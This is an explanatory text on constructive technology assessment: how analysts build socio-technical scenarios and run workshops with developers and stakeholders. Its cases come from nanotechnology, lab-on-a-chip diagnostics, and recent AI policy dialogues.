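After the interviews, an analyst knows what each party plans and what it expects of the others, but not what would happen if they all carried out their plans. The analyst can work this out by writing a socio-technical scenario, a story that follows a technology and people's reactions to it over several years, with each affecting the other.

### Building a socio-technical scenario

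The analyst starts with the dependencies found among the developers and in the interviews, and uses them to work out the endogenous future, which is the future that present commitments and mutual dependencies will tend to produce if nobody intervenes. Unlike a trend line, it includes the reasons people would keep behaving as they do. For example, a trend line might project five years of low sales, and the endogenous future would include the reason, which is that no shop wants to be the first to stock the product. Workshop participants can say whether they recognise this mechanism and ask who might interrupt it.

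The analyst then imagines an intervention, such as a ministry announcing a rule or several firms forming an alliance. The analyst asks how each of the other parties would respond, how whoever intervened would react to them, and where this would leave the technology some years later. Different interventions from the same starting point give different scenarios.

A socio-technical scenario starts with a future close enough to the one developers expect that they recognise it, then adds a repercussion they did not expect, such as a rule that helps the firms that feared it. Analysts find plausible repercussions by drawing on their interviews and on research into how earlier technologies fared.

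Participants have to find a scenario credible, or they will dismiss it as irrelevant to their work. It also has to make them uncomfortable, because a developer who reads only her own expectations has nothing to reconsider. These demands conflict because the uncomfortable parts are the easiest to call unrealistic. Giving every actor a good reason for each move can reduce this conflict. A participant who dislikes the ending then has to say which move would not happen, and the others can debate that claim.

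The analyst also has to decide how far to believe the promises made about a technology. Expectations often rise with early enthusiasm, fall with disappointment and then settle at a more modest level, a pattern that the consultancy Gartner calls the hype cycle. That level would be the most realistic basis for a scenario, but it is also the hardest to know while the technology is young. Today's promises are easy to find but probably inflated. Parandian, who studied organic electronics in the Dutch nanotechnology programme, wrote this problem into one of his scenarios, in which radio tags for security went through hype and then disappointment. The workshop participants went on to discuss at length whether government measures could help to realise the promise of a new technology.

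Taking promises at face value can also draw attention away from the decisions people face now. Rip and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized speculative writing on the ethics of new technologies for this reason. An ethicist who assumes that human enhancement will work can find interesting dilemmas in it, but few concern a choice that a laboratory has to make this year. Starting from existing dependencies keeps the speculation closer to such choices. A scenario that turns out wrong can still have been useful, if a company read about a bad outcome in it and avoided that outcome.

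### The waiting game in food packaging

Te Kulve, another researcher in the programme, followed these steps for food packaging, where producers and retailers were each waiting for others to try nanotechnology first. The first producer to launch such a package would pay to develop something that shoppers might reject or a new rule might restrict, while a producer who waited could learn from the result without spending much. But while everybody waited, shoppers had no product to accept or reject, so the uncertainty that kept companies waiting remained. Researchers call this a waiting game. Its endogenous future is more waiting, even if the technology works and nobody opposes it.

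Te Kulve wrote three scenarios in which somebody tries to end the wait. In "Only a little nano", academic and industrial researchers look for ways to collaborate and receive support for it. Their work leads to niche applications, while the larger promise of nanotechnology gets less attention. The support achieves so little because supermarkets cannot learn from laboratory collaboration what their customers will accept or what the law will allow. This may surprise developers, who often ask for more research support.

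In "Regulation helps", concern about health and safety grows. Small companies move away from nanotechnology, partly because strict rules could make product development too expensive for them. Large established companies welcome regulation because it reduces their uncertainty, and they proceed cautiously. Developers who had thought of regulation as a barrier would have to consider that it might lead large firms to invest, while the founder of a small company would see the scenario as a warning.

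In "Thresholds are passed", a few people recognise the barriers and set up a consortium for product development. They persuade consumer organisations and institutes that study risk to join by arguing that members will have some influence over the technology. Their participation makes the work more legitimate, and money becomes available for research on strategic topics, such as improving the barrier properties of paper and plastic packaging. Pharmaceutical companies then become interested. This is the most successful of the three outcomes for developers, but it requires them to let possible critics in before there is a product. A consumer organisation might hesitate to join, since it would be lending its reputation to packaging that nobody has made yet.

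The three stories share a starting point, so participants can compare what each intervention changes. They can also object to the choice of scenarios. For instance, Te Kulve could have written a fourth in which a supermarket chain promises to sell no nano-packaging and the other chains copy it. If the analyst explains why a scenario is missing, participants can say that it is the one they worry about.

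### An illustration with AI developers that race

Frontier AI developers more often describe their situation as a race, in which each company hurries because it expects the others to. The same steps apply, as the following example with imaginary companies and numbers illustrates.

Two developers, Alder and Birch, sell AI models to hospitals. Both would like to give outside testers eight weeks with each new model before release. But each expects the other to allow only two weeks, and hospitals sign yearly contracts with whichever company has the better model on sale. The hospitals assume the regulator would stop an unsafe model. The regulator has no testers of its own and relies on the companies' reports. The outside testers need the companies' permission to see a model, so they do not complain publicly about the short deadline.

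In the endogenous future, developers cut testing from two weeks to ten days and then to five, even if none of them is careless. The food packaging companies were reluctant to move first, but these developers are afraid to be the first to slow down. Alder shortens its tests because it fears that Birch will, and Birch takes Alder's decision as proof that it was right to hurry.

- **A promise to wait.** Alder and Birch both announce that they will allow eight weeks. A new competitor allows two and wins several contracts. To keep their customers, Alder and Birch offer hospitals "previews" of models that are still in testing. Doctors soon use the previews in daily work, so the longer tests now finish after the model has reached patients. When a preview makes a serious error, a patients' group quotes the promise in court.
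- **Buyers ask for proof.** A group of large hospitals refuses to buy any model without eight weeks of outside testing. The companies comply because they want the contracts. But the hospitals have no say over internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. Alder and Birch put their untested models to work on developing the next generation, and the race continues where no customer can see it.
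- **Eight weeks for everyone.** After an accident, the regulator makes eight weeks compulsory for every new model. Alder and Birch support the rule because no competitor can now undercut them. They then release frequent small updates, none of which counts as a new model. The regulator spends the following year arguing with them about what "new" means.

Every company in these stories acts for reasons its staff would understand, which should make the stories hard to dismiss. They are uncomfortable for developers because a sincere promise fails in the first story and companies evade the purpose of a rule in the third. They should also trouble campaigners who expect a compulsory testing period to be enough. The hospitals, which saw themselves as customers waiting for others to make AI safe, had more influence than they used.

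The diagnosis could still be wrong. If Birch privately thinks that two weeks is enough, it gains nothing from a joint promise, and the first scenario would never start. The analyst would have to ask about this in interviews before writing anything. In a real case, the analyst would also have to consider who wants to hear that the companies are racing, since a company can use the race to excuse a decision it would have made anyway.

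### Scenarios from combinations of variables

Other scenario writers begin with variables. In the simplest version, they choose two important uncertainties, draw them as crossing axes and describe a future for each of the four quadrants. Readers can easily remember the four futures and see at once how they differ, but the writer has to fit everything else around the two uncertainties.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted to avoid this drawback in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), a set of scenarios for policymakers. It started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States,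 the European Union and China, have signed a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four rules for doing so. Applying these rules to all 512 leaves 210. The team then sorted the remaining futures into about ten groups by discussing which were similar and which mattered most to policymakers. This method, called morphological analysis, allows a check on what the writers left out, but the team's judgement narrowed the set more than the rules did.

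Some of the rules also remove futures that a workshop might want to discuss. One excludes an escalating strategic rivalry between the United States and China unless AI agents have already accelerated research, on the grounds that governments would not otherwise give AI such priority. But governments can start a race because they expect a capability, long before anyone has it. Another rule excludes any future with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American. But the Centre defined a narrow lead as less than one year, which includes being behind, so the rule also removes futures in which a Chinese developer is far ahead.

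The Centre says it also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist but are not misused on a large scale. It considered such futures plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. A future's absence from the set therefore does not imply that it is unlikely. The Centre did not assign probabilities to the futures it kept either.

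For readers, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* goes back to sorting the scenarios by two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. In "Plateau", for example, progress slows as developers run out of good training data. One ending is a calm period in which people get used to cheap and useful tools. In the other, an open-weight model is better than expected, and a group of researchers breaks its safeguards against misuse. Criminals use the altered versions to attack businesses and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the open publication of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from AI companies they blame for the attacks.

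That second ending has the responses and repercussions of a socio-technical scenario, and an organiser could use it in a workshop. But the Centre arrived at it by asking which conditions could occur together, whereas te Kulve asked what particular firms were waiting for. The Centre's approach covers a wider range of futures, while te Kulve's gives participants more reason to see their own decisions in the story.

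The two approaches also involve different people. The Centre consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep commercial interests out. One of the experts had previously worked at OpenAI, and several came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After some experts described a long rivalry without open war, the team wrote both endings. But the group included no one then working at a frontier company who could object that a company would not behave as described. A policymaker may prefer that independence, but someone who plans to present the scenarios to developers would need to test them on a few developers first.

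### Scenarios by many writers

Analysts can also ask many people to write their own stories. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) did this in *Anticipating impacts*, using an online survey about generative AI and the news that ran in August and September 2023. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers and 52 content creators, such as journalists and copywriters, all living in the European Union. The "technology developers" were people who said they worked in information technology, so they may not have been building AI or working at a frontier company.

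Each respondent read a short introduction to generative AI and wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters about its possible harms. In a trial run, people had struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves, so the researchers asked each group to write about a main character who shared its role. They paid each respondent £11, with £2 extra for the best tenth of the stories. To discourage respondents from having a chatbot write the story, the researchers blocked pasting into the text box. They still removed 17 stories that showed at least two signs of AI use or haste and 20 that were off topic, which left 119.

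The groups focused on different harms. News consumers wrote most about well-being, such as the distress of someone humiliated by a faked image. Content creators described many ways the quality of journalism could decline, and technology developers paid more attention to safety. All three groups wrote about jobs, politics and social division. The researchers found fifty kinds of harm in all and sorted them into ten themes. The instructions had directed people towards the news, and none of the stories mentioned the environmental costs of AI, although experts often do.

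The respondents also proposed remedies, and this part of the survey resembled the intervention step of a socio-technical scenario. The researchers asked whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change the story each person had written. The most common answer in every group was that the duty would be highly effective. Content creators were the most sceptical, with 29% expecting no effect, compared with 18% of technology developers and 15% of news consumers. Some sceptics thought that people who spread false news would ignore the law. Others expected readers to get used to the labels, as smokers do to warnings on cigarette packets.

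Such answers can help an analyst work out how people might respond to a rule. One writer imagined victims of altered photographs pressing the makers of an image tool, who then required users to prove their identity and alter only pictures of themselves. A developer might not have thought of that demand. But each story contains one person's guess about how everybody else would behave, and none of those people has had a chance to correct it. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that some stories may be implausible for technical or legal reasons, and suggest that experts or other members of the public assess them. Most respondents were white and well educated, so the survey drew on a narrower range of experience than its three groups suggest.

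A survey like this would work best in a CTA workshop as a source of reactions for a scenario. It could not replace the interviews, because respondents had no access to the plans of the companies they wrote about.

### Scenarios by developers

Developers know their own plans best, and may learn from writing the scenario themselves. Betten, Rerimassie and colleagues studied seven student teams that wrote their own scenarios in 2014 (*Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation*, 2018). The teams were taking part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition in which students design micro-organisms with useful new properties. Two social scientists coached them through video calls, e-mails and comments on drafts.

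Each team wrote an application scenario and a techno-moral vignette. The scenario described realistically how people might come to use the team's invention. To write it, students listed the people the invention would affect, invented a typical user and drew up a business plan. The vignette was a short piece of fiction set in a world where the invention was already common. It was meant to bring out effects on people's lives and values that a safety assessment would miss.

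One team, from Darmstadt, changed its design partly because of this work. The students were engineering bacteria to produce a dye for cheap solar cells and had chosen Senegal as an example of where people might use them. They realised that manufacturers would probably make the dye elsewhere and ship it, which is easier with a powder, so they switched to another dye and redesigned the bacteria to produce it. A team from Groningen kept its design, a smart bandage for burns. The students had hoped to sell it in shops but decided to introduce it first in hospitals, where staff could use it under controlled conditions.

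Both changes made the products more practical. Neither came from a disagreement about whether people should want the product, and Betten and colleagues found that the students did not respond much to public values in general. They mainly looked for a better fit between their invention and its users. They became more aware of moral questions, but not of the limits of their own technical knowledge. Developers who write scenarios on their own may also treat society as a source of design requirements. In te Kulve's scenarios, by contrast, other parties have their own aims and can change the outcome.

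The students said that writing a story made them consider questions that a checklist would not have raised. Some also said it helped them be honest. One student admitted that in a competition "you are not always honest in that, because you also want to win". The teams could now present a well-researched account of how their invention might work in practice, as well as its promise. Their experience is relevant to AI companies, which compete for much larger rewards, but a student team has no investors and risks little by describing a problem in public.

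The study has other limits. The teams had volunteered, and the competition already required them to consider the social side of their projects. The two coaches helped to analyse the interviews, and students may have wanted to please them in their answers. Several students said they would have spent less time on the scenarios without the coaching. At an AI company, a coach would probably work with busier people who have less freedom to redesign anything. A small product team that can still change its plans would most resemble the students, and its engineers could write a first draft of the scenarios for outsiders to challenge.

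### Who writes scenarios in computing research

The survey and the student teams belong to a growing practice. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for studies that used scenarios to explore the future of an emerging technology. They found 59 published between January 2015 and January 2025. About two appeared each year until 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21, all but one published in 2022 or later.

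The most common purpose, in 22 studies, was to find out what people needed from a technology or valued in it. One of these used a role-playing game to ask journalists about tools that detect faked videos. Twelve studies helped marginalised groups to imagine technologies of their own. In one, members of an indigenous community in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings and discussed what would help them there. Ten studies aimed to provoke ethical reflection, ten to anticipate threats, and five to explore what people thought of a new kind of device.

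Participants had some role in 56 of the studies. In the other three, the researchers wrote and assessed the scenarios themselves. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 56 by how much influence participants had, and recorded who wrote the scenarios. They defined experts as people with a professional background in the technology or in the field where it would be used.

| Level | What participants did | Studies | Who wrote the scenarios |
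|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Ranked, chose or commented | 21 | Experts in 19, a mix in 2 |
| Include | Altered the researchers' ideas | 13 | Experts in 3, non-experts in 2, a mix in 6, language models in 2 |
| Collaborate | Helped to create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | Experts in 5, non-experts in 5, a mix in 7 |
| Own | Shaped the whole exercise and decided its outcome | 5 | Non-experts in all 5 |

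Non-experts wrote or assessed scenarios in about 64% of the studies, but most often experts wrote the scenario and asked others for their opinion of it. Someone who only comments on a finished scenario can criticize its ending more easily than the problem it starts from.

Barnett and colleagues also found little use of scenarios for regulation and policy, even at conferences on the effects of computing on society. Researchers mostly wanted to improve a technology or learn what people thought of it. None of the five purposes is to work out how several organisations would respond to one another, which was the aim of te Kulve's scenarios. Such studies may exist elsewhere. The search covered only one library and excluded short papers, and the social sciences and futures research have their own journals.

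The review's categories also don't separate participants who can change a technology from those who can't, a distinction that matters for CTA. An engineer who can change a product and a consultant who only knows the field both count as experts. The levels of participation describe how much authority people had in the research project, and a community can have full control of its own scenario without any influence over the company that makes the technology. It is therefore unclear how many of the 59 studies presented a scenario to someone who could act on it.

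## Running the workshop with developers and other stakeholders

Once the scenarios are ready, the organiser can bring together the people whose plans appear in them. Most of these people have so far told only an interviewer what they expect. A CTA workshop, which lasts a few hours, gives those who depend on them their first chance to reply.

### Why both sides have to attend

A company developing a blood test knows which features it can still change cheaply, while a health insurer knows what evidence it needs before it will pay for a test. Neither can work out the other's constraints alone, so a workshop needs both developers ("enactors") and those who compare a technology with its alternatives ("comparative selectors"). Without outsiders, developers have to guess what everyone else will do. Outsiders who meet on their own may end up like the residents of Groningen, who designed feasible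 traffic systems but never met the engineers.

Probing each other's realities, as Garud and Ahlstrom put it, requires participants to ask questions whose answers could change their own plans. A developer that asks a hospital whose budget would pay for a new device may find out why the hospital is unlikely to buy it. Asking whether the hospital likes the device is less useful, because the hospital can say yes without committing itself to anything. The hospital, in turn, can ask the developer which parts of the design are already fixed.

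The workshop also has to be a protected space, where participants can consider a different course without immediate consequences. A company representative who publicly raised the idea of delaying a product could alarm investors, but in a closed meeting the others can ask what a delay would lead to. Even there, some people find it easier than others to look beyond their own interests.

An agreement reached in a protected space does not bind anyone outside it. In France, researchers and local stakeholders worked out together how to run field tests of genetically modified vines, but opponents of genetic modification destroyed the test fields in August 2010.

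### Preparing the participants

Van Merkerk held four workshops on lab-on-a-chip technology at Utrecht University, in a project that ran from May 2005 to February 2006. He limited the subject to medical diagnostics because including environmental monitoring and chemical production would have made the discussion too broad to be useful. Fifty people took part, and each attended one workshop.

To reduce the differences in what participants knew, he first gave everyone two three-page papers, one on the history of the field and its organisations and one on the scientific advances. After reading them, policymakers could follow scientists' arguments, and scientists could see which companies had entered the field.

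Van Merkerk then interviewed each participant for one to two hours and helped them make their own scenario. He used a sheet with four boxes, labelled technological, economic, political and socio-cultural, and started with the one the participant knew best. He might ask a scientist which medical applications would be on the market in 2010, or a policymaker which changes the government would make to Dutch health care. He then asked how the answer affected the other boxes, drew arrows between connected points, and marked barriers in red and helpful factors in green. If there was time, they did the same for 2015. He wrote up each sheet as a story of one or two pages and sent it to the participant for approval.

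Unlike te Kulve's scenarios, each of these 54 gave one person's point of view, leaving the other parties to react at the workshop. Preparing them took a lot of interviewing, but by the time the participants met, they had already thought about politics and money as well as technology. They could also read anonymous copies of the other scenarios on a protected website, sorted by type of organisation.

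The interviews also improved the guest list. For example, some interviewees saw opportunities for biotechnology companies, so van Merkerk invited several. 90% of the people he invited came. He suggests that they felt committed because they had joined a project with several stages, already knew the organiser, and had been promised that it would take no more than a day of their time in total. They may also have wanted to compare their scenarios with other people's. He could not test these explanations. Frontier AI staff may be harder to recruit, since few of the researchers whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to even a single interview.

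### An afternoon in Utrecht

Van Merkerk had rehearsed the workshop with colleagues, who played the various stakeholders while the moderator checked the timing and the instructions. At one of the real workshops, on 1 February 2006, thirteen people had lunch together and at half past twelve sat down at computers linked to a central screen. The system let everybody type in ideas and vote at the same time, so quieter participants had as much input as the others. After two practice questions, they began the first of four rounds.

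The moderator showed the participants ten issues on which the 54 scenarios differed most, checked that everybody understood them, and gave each person three votes. The question of who would really buy the technology in 2010 came first with eight votes. The participants discussed it for half an hour, mainly in relation to tests that consumers could use themselves.

In the second round, participants proposed their own topics. They noticed that some tests would benefit society although no company was developing them, and debated whether large companies or the government should take the lead. Someone suggested small coalitions that would develop, use and finance trials together. Another participant pointed out that they would need cost-effectiveness studies, and several people asked a health professional what these involve and how much they cost.

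In the third round, a ten-minute brainstorm, the participants listed more than fifty technology options. Each option combined an application with a place to use it, such as a device for general practitioners to detect a protein that indicates a heart attack. In the last round, each person chose a favourite option, and the whole group scored the chosen options from zero to ten for feasibility and desirability. The group then discussed why doctors hardly use some good products that already exist. The participants suspected that the way health care is financed was part of the reason, but they did not find a full answer. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire. Van Merkerk later sent the participants of all four workshops a report on what each group had discussed.

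The moderator introduced each round, read out the results of the votes, opened the discussion and ended it on time. He did not push for consensus, and he steered very little because van Merkerk wanted to compare how people interacted under different designs. An organiser without that research purpose could have the moderator intervene more, for example by setting aside part of the afternoon for an issue that received few votes. In the first vote, nobody chose the privacy and availability of genetic information, so the group did not take it up in that round. Voting quickly finds a topic that interests many participants, but it can drop one that matters mainly to people who are absent, in this case patients.

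### Choosing the participants and the opening topic

The four workshops differed in participants and format. Two were for insiders, mainly scientists and companies. The other two mixed scientists and companies with health professionals, policymakers, a health insurer, a venture capitalist and one or two other institutes. In one workshop of each kind, the discussion began with two participants presenting their scenarios, while in the other the group voted on a list of issues.

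The mixed groups could answer questions that the insiders could only guess about. When someone in an insider workshop mentioned health insurance, the others took turns guessing what insurers would do, until a scientist complained that they were drifting off the subject. In a mixed workshop, a health professional asked the insurer, who answered from recent experience. Another health professional said he was glad to have the conversation, because he could never get through to the right person at an insurance company. The insurer said it would like to see calculations of the savings, especially savings that could be made soon, and suggested working them out together.

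However, the mixed groups examined the technology less carefully. Insiders argued at length about whether certain devices could be built. In the mixed workshops, outsiders occasionally asked about technical limits, the scientists replied that technology was not the problem, and the group moved on. Van Merkerk remarks that the same scientists would probably have had trouble with such statements in the laboratory. The mixed groups therefore discussed markets and insurance on the basis of unchecked promises. This weakness would be more serious in a workshop on frontier AI, where people disagree strongly about what the next models will be able to do. An organiser could invite two technical experts who disagree with each other, so that a developer's assurance does not end the discussion.

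Presenting scenarios carried a different risk, because participants could get stuck defending their own. In one insider workshop, a participant attacked another's scenario because he thought this was the purpose of the meeting. One side argued that complex chips would revolutionise health care, and the other that existing technology was already sufficient. They repeated these positions for about a third of the workshop, which delayed other topics. Voting on issues as a group lowers this risk because nobody has to defend an issue as their own.

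Van Merkerk recommends a mixed group and a vote, and his interviews with participants two months later supported this. But his evidence comes from only four workshops, and the long dispute occurred in only one. The mixed group that heard presentations did about as well as the mixed group that voted, so his evidence is stronger for mixing participants than for voting.

Each workshop was limited to fourteen people because a larger group would have struggled to hold one conversation. With so many types of stakeholder, most had only one or two representatives. A single cancellation could remove a whole perspective, and one insurer's personal opinion could be mistaken for the view of all insurers. One participant from outside both medicine and technology found the workshop useful but found it hard to join in. Frontier AI makes these problems worse, since a general-purpose model affects far more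 groups than fourteen people can represent. A workshop on one use of a model, or on one decision a developer is about to make, would be more practical than one on AI in general.

### Giving participants something at stake

Van Merkerk's project was part of NanoNed, the Dutch national nanotechnology programme, whose researchers organised almost twenty CTA workshops. They later concluded that the less successful ones suffered because participants had little at stake. Lab-on-a-chip technology had an advantage here because, when van Merkerk began, scientists in the field already felt it was time to turn their work into products and were looking for ways to reach industry.

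Civil society groups often have less reason to attend. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* (Krabbenborg, 2015) examines four settings in which such groups met nanotechnology developers. One was NanoCap, a project funded by the European Commission from 2006 to 2009, in which five universities helped prepare four environmental organisations and five trade unions for discussions about nanotechnology. Most of the organisations joined because they had been invited. An association of Mediterranean environmental groups feared that very few of its members would be interested, because there was no public discussion of nanotechnology in their countries. It took part anyway, and its members came to welcome the project, so an initial lack of interest need not last.

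Krabbenborg recommends starting with an unresolved problem, then looking for the people involved in it. A developer working on nanotechnology in food or drug delivery would have a duty to take part, but a developer in a field without open questions might not. She also warns against inviting only well-known campaign groups, which are easy to find but may not include everyone affected. In AI, for instance, organisers of a workshop about software that screens job applicants would need to look for rejected applicants, who may not know the software exists.

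### Getting participants to question each other

A discussion can consist of prepared statements even when the right people are present. NanoCap ended with an event at the European Parliament, where the unions and environmental groups presented position papers on safety at work and the precautionary principle. These subjects also concerned the scientists and company representatives in the audience, but Krabbenborg found that they hardly responded.

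During a panel discussion, the moderator, a policy officer from the European Commission, asked what the lack of methods for assessing the risks of nanoparticles meant for European legislation, and how people would decide whether a risk was acceptable once they had assessed it. The companies needed answers because legislation affects their business, and the unions because they had raised the issue themselves. The panellists then described some of their dilemmas and expectations, but they addressed their answers to the moderator and rarely questioned one another.

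The format was probably part of the reason, because the organisations had finished their papers before the event and came to announce a position. Krabbenborg also blames a habitual division of labour, in which developers supply facts about a technology and civil society groups raise concerns. But while a technology is young, what people should worry about depends partly on choices the developers have not yet made.

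The policy officer's questions turned one side's demand into a problem that both sides shared. A moderator could go further by passing a question from one participant to another. She could ask a union what evidence of safety would satisfy it, then ask a company whether it could produce that evidence and what this would cost. The wording of the questions matters too. In van Merkerk's transcripts, some participants asked others to clarify their position, and the discussion continued. Other questions were closer to accusations, and in response people raised their voices and repeated themselves.

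Scenarios can help a moderator by giving everyone the same case to discuss. In the CTA workshops that Krabbenborg studied, participants used the actions and reactions in a scenario to try out ways of dealing with a problem, including new rules and responsibilities. If a participant only repeats her position, the moderator can ask what she would do next in the scenario.

People also question each other more if they have to produce something together. Between 2006 and 2009, the chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, developed a framework for managing the risks of nanoscale materials. They had to agree on what to include, so neither could leave a disagreement unexamined. They used DuPont's production processes as examples because the discussion would otherwise have been too abstract, and the campaign group signed a confidentiality agreement to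 see them. When the two organisations published the framework, a coalition of more than twenty civil society organisations rejected it as "fundamentally flawed". The closed partnership allowed a detailed discussion, but it also kept out the critics who later opposed the result. Krabbenborg thinks the protest was still useful because it showed what was at stake and for whom.

A moderator may also need to widen the range of subjects. The Dutch government paid for 35 projects in a public dialogue on nanotechnology from 2009 to 2011 and wanted them to cover ethical and social questions as well as risks, but risks dominated. People can compare toxic substances with earlier cases, and there are institutions that study them. They have fewer examples to draw on when they discuss how a technology might change what people value or how they treat each other. Some organisers therefore brought their own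 material. Philosophers at the University of Twente wrote short stories about how particular devices affected everyday norms, and researchers in Eindhoven invented future consumer products and asked people whether they would want them.

The dialogue's final report mentioned only a small part of what participants raised. According to Krabbenborg, the committee that wrote it was more interested in the process, such as how many citizens attended, than in what they said. Organisers' reports are also the main public source on recent meetings with frontier AI developers, and they may leave out just as much.

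### AI dialogues in 2025 and 2026

Fathom, an American non-profit, holds the Ashby Workshops, where people from AI companies meet policymakers and others. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) summarises three days of panels, scenario exercises and smaller workshops. In July 2026, the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, held a two-day workshop in Washington with the Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with the economic effects of AI. The Partnership's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes the results. Neither report calls its meeting CTA, but both meetings had some features of CTA.

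| Feature | Ashby Workshops, 2026 | Washington workshop, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | People from frontier developers, not named |
| Other participants | Policymakers, business leaders, faith communities, labour advocates, security experts | Unions, civil society groups, international organisations |
| Interviews with each participant beforehand | None reported | None reported, but the organisers consulted a steering committee |
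| Scenario | AI can replace every job by 2030 | Slow or fast progress in AI by 2030 |
| Parties react to each other's moves | In a simulated negotiation | Not reported |
| Protection | Nobody may attribute a remark without consent | Nobody may attribute a remark |

### The Ashby Workshops

Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no money from corporations, including frontier AI developers, so it can invite critics without worrying that a sponsor will object. Its first meeting took place in Middleburg, Virginia, in January 2025, with 180 leaders from government, business, universities and civil society. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) reports that participants agreed most strongly that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs to learn more about it. They also supported more outside testing of frontier models and rules that could change with the technology.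 They disagreed about whether the country should first attract skilled immigrants or train its own people, and about whether the government should mobilise private companies as it has in national crises.

A similar meeting in Brussels or Beijing would probably not have agreed on American leadership, so that result may reflect the guest list more than it reflects AI. The guests also wanted a wider range of people to help decide the direction of AI, but the meeting was for leaders. Fathom added that many of the most valuable insights would have come from dinners and corridor conversations, which its report does not cover. People may well speak more openly there, but nobody can ensure that a developer talks to the people its product affects.

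On a 2026 panel, national security specialists from three frontier developers agreed that even the people who build AI systems struggle to convey how fast the technology is changing, and that political support for governing it would come more slowly as long as the public did not understand this. This diagnosis is typical of enactors because it treats the public's lack of information as the obstacle. A union official might understand the pace and still want to slow it down. The specialists' jobs also suggest that they did not decide what their companies train and release. A CTA organiser would have wanted some of the people who make those decisions in the room, with outsiders who could question them.

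Other sessions came closer to a bridging event. In a discussion of work, Anthropic said it now did all its coding with Claude, its AI model, up from 40–60% five months earlier. The discussion also covered organisations that had adopted AI without getting the returns they expected, because they had not changed how they worked. Outsiders could have asked Anthropic what it had changed in its own work and what its coding figures measured. The second question matters because Anthropic later said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, which may be a different measure.

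Participants arrived with ideas such as unemployment insurance, a universal basic income and retraining, but the scenario in which AI can replace every job by 2030 led them to ask what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom considers this shift perhaps the most important insight from the exercise. Like the stories by the Twente philosophers, the scenario raised a question about values that people seldom discuss. But it describes an end state, so participants could not use it to examine how a developer, an employer or a union might have acted differently earlier.

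Fathom reports less about the disagreements than about the shared conclusions. In one dispute, two former White House officials, one from the Biden administration and one from the Trump administration, agreed that the stakes were high but differed on policy. One thought that the evidence of continued progress justified measures such as export controls, while the other wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology could develop in several ways. Each position depends on a forecast, so an organiser could have built a scenario from each forecast and asked each official what they would do in the other's scenario.

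Participants in a workshop on children's safety designed an independent body that would rate AI products and have access to companies' private data. They concluded that the most dangerous conversations between children and AI would be ones that no rating system anticipated. In a CTA workshop, the moderator would have asked a developer whether it would share its data, but Fathom does not say whether any developer offered to.

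### The Partnership on AI workshop

The workshop in Washington was smaller, with 46 participants, about a third of them from industry, and it used scenarios more systematically. Partnership on AI does not say who paid for the meeting. The two scenarios drew partly on modelling by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. In the "Slow" scenario, AI improves gradually, and people work fewer hours than they would like or have less regular earnings. In the "Fast" scenario, jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. The participants had to find actions worth taking in 2026 whichever scenario came true.

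The participants worked in small groups, some on the United States and some on the rest of the world. Each group revised a list of proposals that the organisers had drawn up, and the participants then voted for the most promising. Van Merkerk had used voting to choose which contested issues people would discuss. In Washington the vote came at the end and showed where support was growing. That suits an organiser who plans to publish recommendations, but a vote does not reveal people's reasons, which may differ even when they support the same proposal.

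In the American groups, the proposals with more support included higher taxes on wealth created by AI, wider collective bargaining, more generous unemployment insurance and much more training. The other groups favoured open AI models trained on local data, protections for workers in public purchasing, and a say for workers in how companies develop and deploy AI. People agreed on taxing AI wealth but not on which tax to use. Participants on the global track were wary of loans to countries already deep in debt, and tended to see training as useful only if change was slow. Some American participants opposed the government owning part of leading AI companies.

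The participants also disagreed about automatic triggers. Some groups proposed policies, such as expanded unemployment insurance, that would take effect automatically when an indicator passed a set threshold. Supporters could argue that this would save time in the "Fast" future, when a legislature might act too late. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. That objection is about what legislators will do, but the organisers list no national officials or legislators among the participants. The groups were guessing, as van Merkerk's insiders were when they tried to predict what a health insurer would do. A CTA scenario could have developed the dispute by following one trigger over several years, including who chooses the indicator, who supplies the data, and what employers do as the indicator nears the threshold.

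Many participants felt that their proposals might be too small for the disruption in the "Fast" scenario. The scenarios had therefore made them uncomfortable, as a good CTA scenario should. But most of the proposals were for governments, so the developers could discuss them without reconsidering their own plans. One exception was a proposal to pause AI agents already in use pending a review of their effects, which met the strongest opposition in the global discussions. Opponents argued that it was better to deal with risks through design and regulation before deployment. The published account does not show whether this objection came from developers, who would have to carry out the pause, or from people who would lose access to the agents. In a CTA workshop, the moderator would want to hear from both groups and would ask the developers which parts of the design they could still change.

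## Role-play and tabletop exercises with AI companies

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which participants play organisations and make decisions in an unfolding scenario. Each decision changes the situation that everyone else faces. For example, a developer who opposes a pause on AI agents might take part with other people playing a rival company and the regulator. If the rival accepted a pause, she would have to decide what to do, whereas in a discussion she could oppose the pause without showing how she would respond.

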